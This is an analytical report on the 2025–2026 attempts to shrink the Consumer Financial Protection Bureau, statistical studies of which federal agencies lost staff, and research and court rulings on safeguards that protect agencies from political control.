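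Republicans have long argued that the bureau has too much centralised power and does not answer to Congress, as AP's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency’s next permanent* (2026) notes. A single director could write rules for a whole industry, a new president might have to wait years to replace that director, and Congress could not use the yearly budget to object. In 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would block any nominee for director until Congress replaced the post with a board and made the bureau depend on appropriations.

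Defenders replied that Congress also funds the other bank regulators outside the yearly budget, because lenders could otherwise lobby Congress to cut their funding. They added that the bureau faces limits that most of those regulators do not, including the cap on its funding and a council of financial regulators that can veto its rules by a two-thirds vote. The comparison works well for funding but less well for leadership, since boards run the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

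The Supreme Court settled both disputes before 2025. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it struck down the director's removal protection 5–4 and left the rest of the act in force. Four years later, it upheld the bureau's funding 7–2. The bureau therefore entered Trump's second term with its duties and funding intact, under a director the president could dismiss at any time.

### From the stop-work order to the injunction

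Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra, on 1 February 2025, about 20 months before the end of his term. Six days later he made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acting head of the bureau. Vought told staff to stop examinations, investigations and work on rules, and then to do no work without permission. He also told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. Trump and Vought have said they want to close the bureau, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB nominee Johnson pledges to restore accountability at agency* (2026).

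The National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU) sued on 9 February, and consumer groups joined the case, *NTEU v. Vought*. The bureau's leaders were then planning to dismiss about 90% of some 1,750 staff. On 14 February the government agreed to hold off while Amy Berman Jackson, a federal district judge in Washington, considered the case. On 28 March she issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the courts decide the case. According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the injunction forbids mass dismissals that would stop the bureau from doing its required work. The bureau may dismiss individuals only for their own performance or misconduct, and it may not destroy its records.

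The government appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 11 April that court loosened the injunction, allowing the bureau to lay off people it had individually assessed and found unnecessary to its statutory duties. Six days later the bureau sent layoff notices to nearly everyone, which would have left about 200 people. Court filings put the number of notices at 1,483, while the Washington Examiner's *Consumer watchdog agency begins sweeping layoffs and changes in operations* reported more than 1,500, or about 88% of the staff. The recipients were to lose computer access the next evening and their jobs on 16 June.

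Jackson blocked the layoffs on 18 April, before they could take effect, and ten days later the appeals court restored her full ban. Six days would have been very little time to assess about 1,700 people individually, and this haste probably hurt the government's case more than the size of the cut did.

A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit overturned the injunction by 2 votes to 1 on 15 August 2025, but delayed the effect of its ruling so that the union could ask the full court for a rehearing. On 17 December the full court agreed to rehear the case and vacated the panel's decision. It heard arguments on 24 February 2026. The layoffs therefore remained blocked even during the four months when the government had a favourable ruling.

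In March 2026 the bureau proposed a smaller cut, from 1,174 staff to 556 (53%), and asked the full court to let it begin immediately. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) describes this as a cut of about two-thirds, which is correct only if the count includes people who had left since early 2025.

On 19 June the full court denied the CFPB's motion to modify the stay, but it sent the injunction back to Jackson to decide whether the new plan and other recent changes justified altering it. It also declined to give her a 45-day deadline. Four judges would have settled the legal questions before sending anything back, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026).

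Jackson did not rule on the question. On 10 July she granted a joint request from the bureau and the union to pause the dispute so that a new director could decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw the plan. The injunction stays in force during the pause. If the Senate has not confirmed a director by 3 January 2027, the two sides must tell Jackson the next day whether the pause should continue, according to National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026).

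| Date | Staff at the bureau | Staff its leaders planned to keep |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1,748 | No plan yet |
| April 2025 | About 1,700 | About 200 |
| March 2026 | 1,174 | 556 |
| July 2026 | 1,069 | 556, with the plan on hold |

### Duties that need people

The employees kept their jobs because of an argument about the bureau's legal duties. Employment law alone would not have protected them. Congress ordered the bureau to perform particular tasks, which it cannot do without staff. If the executive dismisses so many employees that the tasks become impossible, it has in effect repealed the act, which only Congress can do. Jackson found that the union and its allies were likely to win on this point.

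The government first argued, as it had in the probationers' case, that disputes over federal jobs belonged before the Merit Systems Protection Board and similar bodies, not in Jackson's court. The August panel accepted this argument for the union's claims. The consumer groups had lost no jobs, so the panel rejected their claims on another ground. Federal law generally lets people challenge a specific, final decision by an agency. In the panel's view, no official had formally decided to close the bureau, and the groups had treated many separate actions, such as cancelled contracts and stop-work emails, as a single decision to do so.

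This is a serious objection, because courts are badly placed to supervise an agency's daily operations. But accepting it would reward an administration for dismantling an agency piece by piece. Individual appeals would not prevent the dismantling because, as at 18F, they protect employees, not the agency.

The government also relied on the president's authority over the executive branch. The act sets the bureau's duties but not its staff numbers, and the bureau says its leaders may decide how many people it needs. Its chief legal officer told GAO that the bureau was looking for ways to fulfil those duties as a smaller, more efficient operation. That was hard to believe when the plan was to keep 200 people and the bureau's leaders had said they wanted it closed. It is more plausible under the plan to keep 556, which leaves some staff in supervision, enforcement, complaints, research and rule-writing.

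The revised plan shows that the argument can protect an agency from cuts that make required work impossible, but does not entitle it to keep its old workforce. If 556 people can do the minimum the act requires, the law may allow the bureau to dismiss the rest. That minimum is lower where the act is vague or leaves the bureau a choice. A judge can easily check whether the bureau maintains a required complaints line, but the bureau could examine banks far less often and still be doing so "periodically," as the act requires. The act sets almost no minimum for enforcement, where the bureau plans to cut staff by 80%.

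The full D.C. Circuit has not yet ruled on the argument. A temporary order based on that argument has blocked most of the layoffs for more than 20 months, but a future agency cannot count on the same result.

### The staff left anyway

The injunction stops the bureau from dismissing people, but many have left on their own. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the bureau lost 679 employees through retirements and voluntary departures, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a second review published on 1 December 2026. The plan to keep 556 of the original 1,748 employees would have cut 1,192. Departures accounted for 57% of that number before the bureau carried out any of the planned layoffs.

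The bureau's leaders gave employees reasons to leave by giving many of them little to do, reducing benefits, closing the regional offices and moving to a smaller headquarters. In summer 2026 they ordered remote and regional staff to move to Washington and threatened to dismiss anyone who refused. The order applied to about 450 people, and some 200 regional employees have left since, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Won’t Force Employees to Move to D.C., The American Banker Reports*. The July agreement to pause the layoff case did not cover the order. The union has since told its members that the bureau has no short-term plans to reissue the notices.

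These departures can be turned into a yearly rate:

1 − (1,069 ÷ 1,748)^(1 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.28

The bureau lost about 28% of its staff a year. At that rate, it would fall from 1,069 people in July 2026 to 556 around the middle of 2028, before the next presidential inauguration. The rate could slow, because the people most ready to leave have probably gone and some of the early departures followed the government-wide offer of paid leave. But the fall from 1,174 in March 2026 to 1,069 in July was almost as fast.

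A planned layoff lets managers decide which posts to keep, but when staff resign, the agency may lose the people it needs most, since specialists can find other work more easily. A watchdog audit in October 2026 found that staff losses had hampered the bureau's ability to protect its systems and that the bureau had been slow to fix serious weaknesses, according to Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures*. Bracken (2026), in *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*, reported the chief information officer's response that the audit lacked context and ignored "significant improvements". Because the bureau holds sensitive financial records, losing even a small team can affect people who have never dealt with it.

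### Money that the director has to request

The bureau's funding was protected from a hostile appropriations committee, but a simple majority in both chambers could still cut it. On 4 July 2025 Trump signed a budget law that lowered the cap on that funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses, still adjusted for labour costs. This 46% cut would reduce the previous 2025 cap of about $823 million to about $446 million.

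Republicans cut the bureau's funding cap by nearly half through budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures that avoids the usual need for 60 votes in the Senate. Senate Republicans had first proposed a cap of zero, but the chamber's parliamentarian advised that this did not qualify for the procedure. Republicans could pass the smaller cut without the Democratic votes they would have needed to abolish the bureau.

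The lower cap does not force the bureau to carry out its layoffs. Its chief financial officer told the court that the bureau could afford its current staff indefinitely if its spending grew no faster than an official index of labour costs. The officer credited savings and efficiencies, along with the staff departures. This weakens the bureau's claim that its changed finances are a reason to lift the injunction. A later director would find it harder to rebuild, because the old workforce of about 1,750 would probably cost more than the new cap allows.

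A director can also drain the bureau's funds without any vote by requesting no money from the Federal Reserve, which pays what the director requests. Mick Mulvaney, an acting director in Trump's first term, requested nothing for one quarter in 2018 and ran the bureau from its reserves.

Vought's later refusal went further because it relied on a claim that the bureau had no lawful source of money. The act lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". In November 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that this phrase meant profit after expenses. The Federal Reserve was then running a loss, so on that reading the bureau had nothing to draw on.

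Three district courts have rejected this interpretation. The latest ruling came on 25 September 2026, in a suit by 22 states and the District of Columbia. The Oregon court held that refusing to request money violated both administrative law and the separation of powers, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). The money has kept coming only because judges ordered the administration to request it. An act that required the Federal Reserve to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date would not have let Vought try to cut off the money this way.

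### What stopped and what continued

GAO found in December that the bureau had closed 83% of its open examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The bureau had historically opened between 8 and 56 cases a year, but it has opened only one under its new priorities. That case concerned Synapse, a financial technology company that could not account for $60 million to $90 million of customers' deposits. The fine was $1, according to *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* in Popular Information, a newsletter critical of the administration. Synapse was bankrupt, and even a token penalty can let the bureau compensate victims from a fund of other companies' fines.

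The bureau's own figures show that between July 2025 and June 2026 it closed 1,327 of its 1,552 open supervisory actions and cut its scheduled examinations roughly in half, according to Money Talks News' *Trump’s CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions*. It also closed about 40% of its pending investigations and ended 16 settled orders early, as National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* reports.

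The bureau explains these decisions as a change of priorities. It says it wants to concentrate on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses, and its stated concerns include military families, mortgages, debt collection and errors in credit reports. It also says earlier leaders stretched the law and punished companies for choices that customers had made freely. A new administration is entitled to narrow an agency's aims, and most companies whose orders ended early had already paid what they owed. But the bureau has brought only one new case in more than a year, which is very little enforcement even for those narrower aims.

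Some of the consequences will be difficult to reverse. The bureau had ordered Navy Federal, a credit union for military families, to refund $80.2 million in overdraft fees, but it cancelled the order in July 2025. Popular Information reports that the credit union has paid its $15 million fine but none of the refunds. The bureau also dropped a suit accusing Capital One of misleading savers out of more than $2 billion in interest. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so no later director can bring the same claims. New York's attorney general has filed a similar suit.

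The bureau continued to receive complaints, about 8.27 million in the year to June 2026, although people must now verify an email address and a mobile number before they file. The act requires a complaints system, and its survival fits the pattern of clearly mandatory work lasting longer than optional work. But the number of complaints received shows little about whether anyone resolved them. GAO could not fill all such gaps because the bureau gave it no information for its January report, citing the lawsuit, and did not answer its later questions about supervisory trends.

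Lenders also rely on some of the bureau's work, such as the average prime offer rate, a weekly estimate of the mortgage rate that low-risk borrowers pay. If the rate on an ordinary first mortgage is at least 1.5 percentage points above it, federal rules class the loan as higher-priced and impose extra requirements, such as an account that sets money aside for property tax and insurance. Without up-to-date figures, a lender could not be sure which rules applied to a new loan. Lenders therefore had a practical reason to press the bureau to keep publishing the figures, even if they welcomed fewer examinations, though it is less clear whether they did.

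Other enforcers have taken over part of the work the bureau abandoned. States have brought more cases of their own and hired former bureau staff, and Chopra now leads a new consumer agency in California. The law firm Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated, But The Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem* (2026) describes private lawyers training to bring claims that the bureau dropped. Consumers will benefit unevenly, depending on where they live and whether a case is worth a lawyer's time. The bureau has also stopped joining multistate examinations, so states must do that work without its staff.

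### Waiting for a director

The Senate has had no part in choosing who runs the bureau since Chopra's dismissal. Vought served as acting director until the time limit on his acting service expired, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, replaced him on 1 August 2026. Trump has nominated three people for the permanent post, according to Mondaq's *Brian Johnson Nominated As New CFPB Director*. The law can extend an acting head's time while the Senate considers a nominee, so a president can keep an acting head in place for many months by making nominations.

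Brian Johnson, the third nominee, was deputy director in Trump's first term and most recently a Capital One executive. He has called the bureau "ripe for reform" but also "capable of great good". At his hearing on 23 July he said he did not intend to eliminate it and called it "a creature of statute", according to National Law Review's *CFPB Nominee Says He Does Not Intend to Eliminate Bureau*. He promised an open mind on staffing but would not concede that cutting the workforce to about 560 would harm the bureau's work. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called him "the next hatchet man". His answers fit either a modest recovery or the full March plan.

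The committee approved Johnson by 13 votes to 11 on 17 September, with every Democrat opposed, according to Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026). At the start of December the bureau still had no confirmed director. If the Senate does not vote by the end of the year, the nomination goes back to Trump, who would have to submit a new one.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the Senate when it considers any new nominee for director. They could reject a nominee who supports the layoffs, but that could leave the bureau under another acting director. They could also vote to restore the old funding cap, though Trump could veto the bill.

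## Were the 2025 cuts aimed at new agencies or at disliked ones?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and 18F were both younger than most federal bodies, Trump's allies had attacked both by name, and both lost their probationary employees before their tenured ones. Newness, dislike or ease of removal could therefore explain the cuts at either agency, so we can't settle the question from these two cases. To separate the three explanations, we need cases or data in which these factors don't occur together.

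### What each explanation predicts

If the administration cut agencies because they were new, young agencies should have lost more than old ones of similar political standing, and young agencies that the president liked should also have been cut. If it cut agencies because they were disliked, losses should follow an agency's reputation with the president's party, whatever its age, and agencies he favoured should have been spared or have grown. If it cut the people who were easiest to remove, recent hires should have lost their jobs at higher rates than their colleagues in almost every agency, including those nobody disliked.

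The explanations can also be true at the same time, since a president who wants to shrink a disliked agency may well start with the employees who have the fewest rights of appeal.

### Ratings of agency ideology

Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford, posted the first statistical test on 20 February 2025, a week after the mass dismissals began. He used ratings that Mark Richardson, Joshua Clinton and David Lewis had published in 2018. The ratings came from a 2014 survey in which more than 1,500 federal executives said whether particular agencies' policy views were liberal, conservative or neither. Scores run from −2 (most liberal) to +2 (most conservative). The layoffs cannot have influenced the ratings, because the survey took place a decade earlier.

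Policy Analysis Lab's *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs* reproduces the test for 118 agencies. The outcome is whether an agency had any layoffs, and the model estimates the probability as:

P(layoffs) = −1.14 − 0.21 × ideology + 0.02 × ln(staff) + 0.056 × ln(budget)

Each point towards the conservative end of the scale lowers the probability of layoffs by 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 29. An agency rated −1 is therefore 42 points more likely to have had layoffs than one rated +1 with the same staff and budget. Doubling an agency's budget adds about 4 points, and staff numbers make no clear difference. Together the three traits account for 27% of the variation in layoffs between agencies.

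Bonica concluded that the dismissals had "nothing to do with 'efficiency'", as ZME Science quotes him. The model cannot show that, because it has no measure of efficiency and leaves most of the variation unexplained. It also omits an agency's age and its share of probationary staff, so it cannot compare dislike of an agency with those two explanations.

Exemptions may also explain part of the result. The February order exempted immigration and law enforcement, and several of the agencies with the most conservative reputations do that work. The choice of exemptions was political, but protecting border officers is different from punishing agencies for being liberal.

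Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, repeated the test with layoffs up to 12 May 2025 and a newer measure of ideology. Wu paired each of 123 agencies with every other and asked three language models, all released before the layoffs, which agency in each pair people perceive as more liberal. A statistical model turned the 7,503 comparisons, each run three times, into a score for every agency. Each language model's scores predicted layoffs, and their correlations with the 2014 survey ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The language models' training data may have included the survey's results, so the scores can't be treated as fully independent of the survey.

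Wu also scored agencies on how strongly people see them as producing or spreading knowledge. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Education scored near the top. Agencies with higher scores were more likely to have layoffs, even after Wu controlled for ideology, staff and budget. In the version that used the 2014 ideology ratings, each point towards the conservative end still lowered the odds of layoffs by about 70%. However, the knowledge scores have no outside benchmark, and NASA, which also scored near the top, lost only 6.3% of its staff in 2025.

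Both tests count an agency that dismissed a few dozen people the same as one that lost nearly everyone. Headcounts show a weaker political pattern. The Defense Department and the armed services have conservative reputations, but Pew Research Center's figures imply that their civilian staff fell by 9.1% in 2025, compared with 10.9% in the rest of the government. The newsletter Apricitas Economics, which excludes hospitals and the postal service, puts both losses at 12.4%. Wu counted only forced layoffs, but the resignation offer and the hiring freeze reduced staff in agencies of every political reputation.

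No peer-reviewed study seems to have tested statistically yet whether the 2025 cuts were aimed at new agencies or disliked ones. *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* (Lewis 2026) examines motives instead. Lewis, who also compiled the data on agency survival and helped produce the 2018 ratings, traces the cuts to Trump's long-standing view of civil servants as a hostile "deep state" and to the theory that a president holds all executive power. He also describes a motive that has little to do with any one agency's reputation and threatens regulators in general, old or new. In November 2024, Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy argued that two Supreme Court rulings had made thousands of federal rules unlawful, and that large staff cuts were therefore justified.

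### Who left, and how

Dismissals accounted for a small part of the fall in staff. In December 2025 Kupor estimated that about 317,000 people would leave during the year, around 24,000 of them involuntarily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). Reductions in force (RIFs) accounted for 17,000 of the involuntary departures, and American University (2026) attributes the other 7,000 to dismissals of probationary employees. OPM attributed 129,000 departures to routine attrition and 21,000 to early retirement or buyouts. That leaves about 143,000, close to the number who took deferred resignation. Reduced hiring, which these counts exclude, accounts for nearly half of the workforce's shift from growth to decline on Pew's figures.

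The official count of 7,000 dismissed probationers is far below the 25,000 whom agencies dismissed in February. Reinstatements probably explain much of the gap, because an agency that cancels a dismissal may also remove it from its records. The Partnership for Public Service's *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE* explains that the data are also hard to check because OPM began grouping dismissals for performance with deaths under "other separations". The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the administration, subtracted the usual number of deaths from that category and estimated that agencies dismissed 3,800 people for performance in February and March 2025, about twice as many as in the same months of 2021.

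Some "voluntary" departures were also made under pressure, since people who accepted months of paid leave knew that they might otherwise be laid off. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) found that the 2025 reforms temporarily increased burnout and job searches among federal employees. Dislike of an agency can also cause resignations without any order from the president. An earlier study found that departures rise in a new president's first year at agencies whose missions clash with the president's party, according to Government Executive's *Who Is Most Likely to Leave Government During the First Year*.

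The best comparison of recent hires with everyone else comes from GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), which covers 11 agencies with health or safety missions. In 2025 about 19% of their probationary employees left, compared with 15% of all employees and about 14% of employees not on probation. The gap varied widely between agencies.

| Agency | All employees who left | Probationary employees who left |
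|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 30.2% | 41.6% |
| Energy | 19.0% | 34.3% |
| Health and Human Services | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| Transportation Security Administration | 11.2% | 47.0% |
| Veterans Affairs | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Defense | 14.1% | 14.4% |
| Interior | 30.9% | 22.4% |

Interior is probably an exception because its National Park Service relies on seasonal workers, whose appointments end every year.

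These figures give only limited support to the idea that recent hires left because they were easy to dismiss. GAO classifies 17.8% of probationers' departures as involuntary, compared with 18.1% for all staff. Multiplying those shares by the departure rates gives forced exit rates of 3.3% and 2.7%, so forced exits explain only about 0.6 points of the nearly 4-point gap in departure rates. Resignations explain most of the rest. New employees often leave at higher rates in ordinary years too, and GAO gives no earlier year for comparison.

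GAO's data may understate the effect of weak job protection. Its "probationary" group includes newly promoted managers and people on conditional appointments, some of whom had finished probation. GAO also did not cover the CFPB, the Department of Education, USAID or the General Services Administration (GSA). A probationer who resigned in January to avoid a likely dismissal in February would also count as a voluntary departure.

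The number of probationers at the 11 agencies fell by about 101,000, from 333,000 to 232,000, but only about 53,000 left their agencies. The rest of the decline occurred because more people completed probation than the agencies hired.

Losses by age follow a similar pattern. People under 35 went from 18% of the workforce to 16.8%. On Pew's totals, their number fell by about 16%, compared with 9% for older staff. MeriTalk quotes Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, as saying that a disproportionate number of "young, tech-savvy" employees were forced out. Some were, but a hiring freeze also makes a workforce older, since many recruits are young and existing staff get older.

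### Old targets and new favourites

Nobody seems to have tested whether an agency's age predicted its staff losses in 2025. In a rough check using Pew's list of 29 departments and larger agencies, the median loss was 12.5% among the 17 founded before 1950 and 23.6% among the 12 founded later.

That difference appears to support the newness explanation, but it depends partly on how we date the agencies. If Veterans Affairs dates from 1989, when it became a department, and Social Security from 1995, when it became independent, the medians are 13.8% and 17.2%. The newer agencies also do different work. They include those responsible for housing, education, foreign aid, the environment and consumer finance, and Republicans had wanted to cut most of these agencies for years. The Department of Homeland Security, founded in 2002, is the youngest department on the list and had the smallest loss,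 1.6%.

Age and political standing are easier to tell apart in individual cases. The table below bases standing on what Trump and his officials said about a body or asked it to do, because inferring dislike from the cuts would be circular.

| Body | Founded | Political standing | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency for International Development (USAID) | 1961 | Disliked: Trump said "radical lunatics" ran it | Staff down 92.4% |
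| Department of Education | 1979 | Disliked: Trump had campaigned to close it | Staff down 42.6% |
| CFPB | 2010 | Disliked: its acting head wanted it closed | Staff down 28.8% |
| 18F | 2014 | Disliked: Musk declared it "deleted" | Closed |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 1958 | Not a target | Staff down 3.5% |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | 2003 | Favoured: central to Trump's deportation plans | Staff up 36.1% |
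| US Tech Force | 2025 | Favoured: the administration's own creation | Began recruiting |

The administration dismantled USAID even though the agency was 63 years old and its work rested on the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. Brookings, a think tank, describes how the DOGE team, without asking Congress to change that law, dismissed staff, cut off their computer access and took the sign off the building.

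ICE is a good test of whether governments dismiss whoever is easiest to remove. It gained about 7,500 employees in 2025 and ended the year with 28,272, so at least a quarter of its staff had joined that year. Many of them would have been easy to dismiss, yet the administration kept hiring. The July 2025 budget law that nearly halved the CFPB's funding cap also gave ICE about $30 billion, partly to recruit more officers. ICE is less useful for testing whether new agencies are vulnerable to cuts, because it was already 22 years old and had inherited staff and duties from older bodies.

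Government technology offers the clearest comparison for a young programme. The US Digital Corps, started in 2021 under President Biden, placed early-career technologists in agencies for two years. DOGE gutted both the Digital Corps and 18F, according to Fortune (2026), but the US Tech Force that followed also recruits mainly early-career technologists for two-year terms. Kupor calls it a way to scale up and learn from earlier programmes. Its design differs in that it works with private companies, but an administration worried about new programmes or inexperienced staff would be unlikely to start another one.

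These examples show that new agencies are not always cut first. They cannot show how often being new adds to the risk, because they are not a random sample. Every agency on Pew's list was also at least 14 years old, well past the early years in which Carpenter and Lewis found the highest risk of termination.

### Dismissed by mistake, dismantled on purpose

Ease of removal best explains which individuals were dismissed in February. On 13 February 2025 the Department of Energy dismissed about 350 people from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The administration did not object to that work. According to Brookings, the department reversed the dismissals within 24 hours, after a backlash. Weak job protection exposed people in agencies of every kind, but those whose work the administration valued, such as the Justice Department's lawyers,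 had a better chance of staying or being reinstated.

Dislike explains the attacks on whole agencies much better. USAID reported dismissing only 270 probationers, about 6% of its staff at the end of 2024, yet it lost more than 90% of its workforce. Most of those people had more job protection than probationers, but the administration removed them anyway. The Department of Education and the CFPB also lost far more staff than they could have by dismissing only recent hires.

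Newness may still have contributed indirectly, because a new agency may have many employees on probation or no statute establishing it, but these weaknesses matter mainly when the agency's opponents are in power. ICE could lose its political support under a new president, although the officers it hired in 2025 should have finished probation by January 2029.

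## Which safeguards have held when an agency came under attack?

Politicians who create an agency know that its opponents may win power one day. Many therefore add insulation, meaning design features that limit a later president's or legislature's control. They may give the agency's leaders fixed terms, cap the board seats one party can hold, or let the agency send its budget request to Congress without White House approval. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration tested most of these features.

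### Why politicians insulate agencies

In Terry Moe's explanation, a majority that expects to lose an election tries to make its policy hard to reverse, because interest groups reward legislators less for a policy that may last only two or four years. To do this, the majority gives up some of its own control over the agency so that its successors can't have that control either.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, also writing in 1989, argue that the House, the Senate and the president may all prefer a new policy to the old one, but that each suspects the others will change it later. The greatest worry is the president, who will run the agency. A promise not to interfere isn't credible by itself, but detailed duties and fixed procedures make it credible by removing the means of breaking it.

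In his 2004 study, Lewis pointed out a problem with both accounts. Congress writes the safeguards into law, so an election that puts an agency at risk can also produce a majority that removes them. His own explanation is that presidents' views differ widely from one to the next, while the views of Congress's centrist members change slowly. An agency that presidents can't steer stays closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish it.

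### Do insulated agencies last longer?

Lewis tested this on 423 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which the government had terminated 250 by the end of 1997. He recorded each agency's safeguards and estimated how they changed its lifespan, with controls for its type of work, whether it was temporary, and whether one party controlled the government when it began. His model is:

ln(T) = 2.26 + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + 1.39ε

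T is the number of years until termination, each x equals 1 if the agency has a given feature and 0 if not, and ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution. An agency with none of the features has a median life of exp(2.26), or 9.6 years. Each feature multiplies the median by exp(b).

| Feature | Share of agencies | Median life multiplied by | Estimated chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
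| Created by statute | 42% | 1.6 | 20 to 30 points higher |
| Outside normal White House budget review | 9% | 4.1 | About 60%, against 20% without |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 14% | 1.5 (weak evidence) | About 35%, against 25% |
| Limit on seats held by one party | 5% | 3.2 | More than twice as high |
| Run by a board or commission | Not given | 0.5 | About a third as high |
| Regulates | Not given | 2.6 | About 48%, against 25% |

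Lewis suggests that boards do badly in these figures because their reputation for slowness makes them easier targets. Multiplying his estimates gives a board with fixed terms for its members a median life about 23% shorter than that of an agency with a single head and no fixed term. If the board also has a party limit, its median life is about 2.5 times as long. The protection therefore comes mainly from the party limit, which only 23 agencies had.

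Over four years, or one presidential term, the same formula gives an agency with none of these features a 74% chance of survival, a regulator created by executive action 90%, and a regulator created by statute 95%. Those figures average over friendly and hostile presidents. In a second model that included the safeguards, a change of party in the White House still raised the hazard rate by 65%.

Lewis assumed that insulated agencies make policy closer to Congress's wishes, because he had no measure of policy that worked across agencies. A coalition strong enough to win a party limit or a budget exemption may also be strong enough to defend the agency later, and his controls can't fully separate the coalition's effect from the safeguard's. The 39 agencies outside normal budget review are also an unusual group that includes Amtrak, the Congressional Budget Office and the Panama Canal Company,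 so their long lives may be a poor guide to how long a regulator would last.

### Safeguards that expose young agencies

In a smaller study, *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) found that some safeguards initially made an agency more likely to be terminated. They followed 63 federal bodies created between 1933 and 1936, during President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. All of them began in the same economic crisis, under a Democratic president and Congress, which makes their designs easier to compare. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and 19 had lasted five years or less. Democrats also held the presidency and Congress when 83% of the terminations occurred.

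A board raised a body's risk of termination until the body was about six and a half years old and lowered it after that. Independence from any larger department did the same, with the change at about five and a half years. Based on the published estimates, a two-year-old body with a board had nearly nine times the risk of one without, but a 20-year-old body with a board had about an eighth of the risk. These multiples are very rough because they are based on only 63 bodies, but both effects also reversed with age when Boin and colleagues used fewer controls.

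One possible reason, which the study does not test, is that a young body inside a department has a cabinet secretary to defend it, while an independent board has to find its own defenders. The study also found no clear benefit from creation by statute after accounting for other features, and no clear harm from a sunset clause, which sets an end date in advance.

Boin and colleagues conclude that designers should make agencies flexible enough to change their structure and mission as conditions change, which they call "design for adaptation". The idea is plausible, since several well-protected agencies ended early and several exposed ones survived. But they did not measure how well any agency adapted. They inferred that adaptation mattered because design left some of the variation in survival unexplained, and luck or strong allies could also explain that variation.

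### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Many independent commissions relied on legal limits on the removal of their members, and most of that protection is now gone. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, which left only Republicans. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

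A district court ordered Slaughter's return under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the same commission. The Supreme Court suspended the order, so she was out of office while the case continued. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it. Chief Justice Roberts classed the FTC as executive because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. Few regulators could do their work without at least one of these powers.

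Roberts also argued that voters need to know whom to blame when an agency fails, and that agencies independent of the president tend to become more dependent on Congress. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution contains no provision on removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, noted that Congress gave these commissions broad powers on the understanding that no president would control them, and that taking the powers back would now probably require enough votes to override a veto.

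The same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, for mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before taking office. The court held 5–4 that her removal protection was constitutional, that she was entitled to notice and a hearing, and that judges could keep her in office while she sued. Roberts based the exception on the Federal Reserve's historical precedents, the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept out of the president's full control. A regulator for a new industry would struggle to point to similar precedents. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far and reports that Justice Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

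A body that only investigates and publishes might have a better chance of keeping removal protection. Roberts contrasted executive power with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. He did not decide whether officials with only those powers can have removal protection. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the dissenters thought the ruling would reach even the Chemical Safety Board, which mainly investigates industrial accidents and cannot set safety standards or impose fines.

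The commissions themselves survive. In earlier cases the court cut out the unlawful removal clause and left the rest of the act in force, and Roberts indicated that this remains the usual approach. A fixed term now sets only the longest time a member can serve without reappointment. Fixed terms gave limited protection even before 2025. Lewis cites research showing that presidents took about two years on average to win control of the National Labor Relations Board through ordinary appointments. Limits on how many seats one party may hold are also weaker, because a president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

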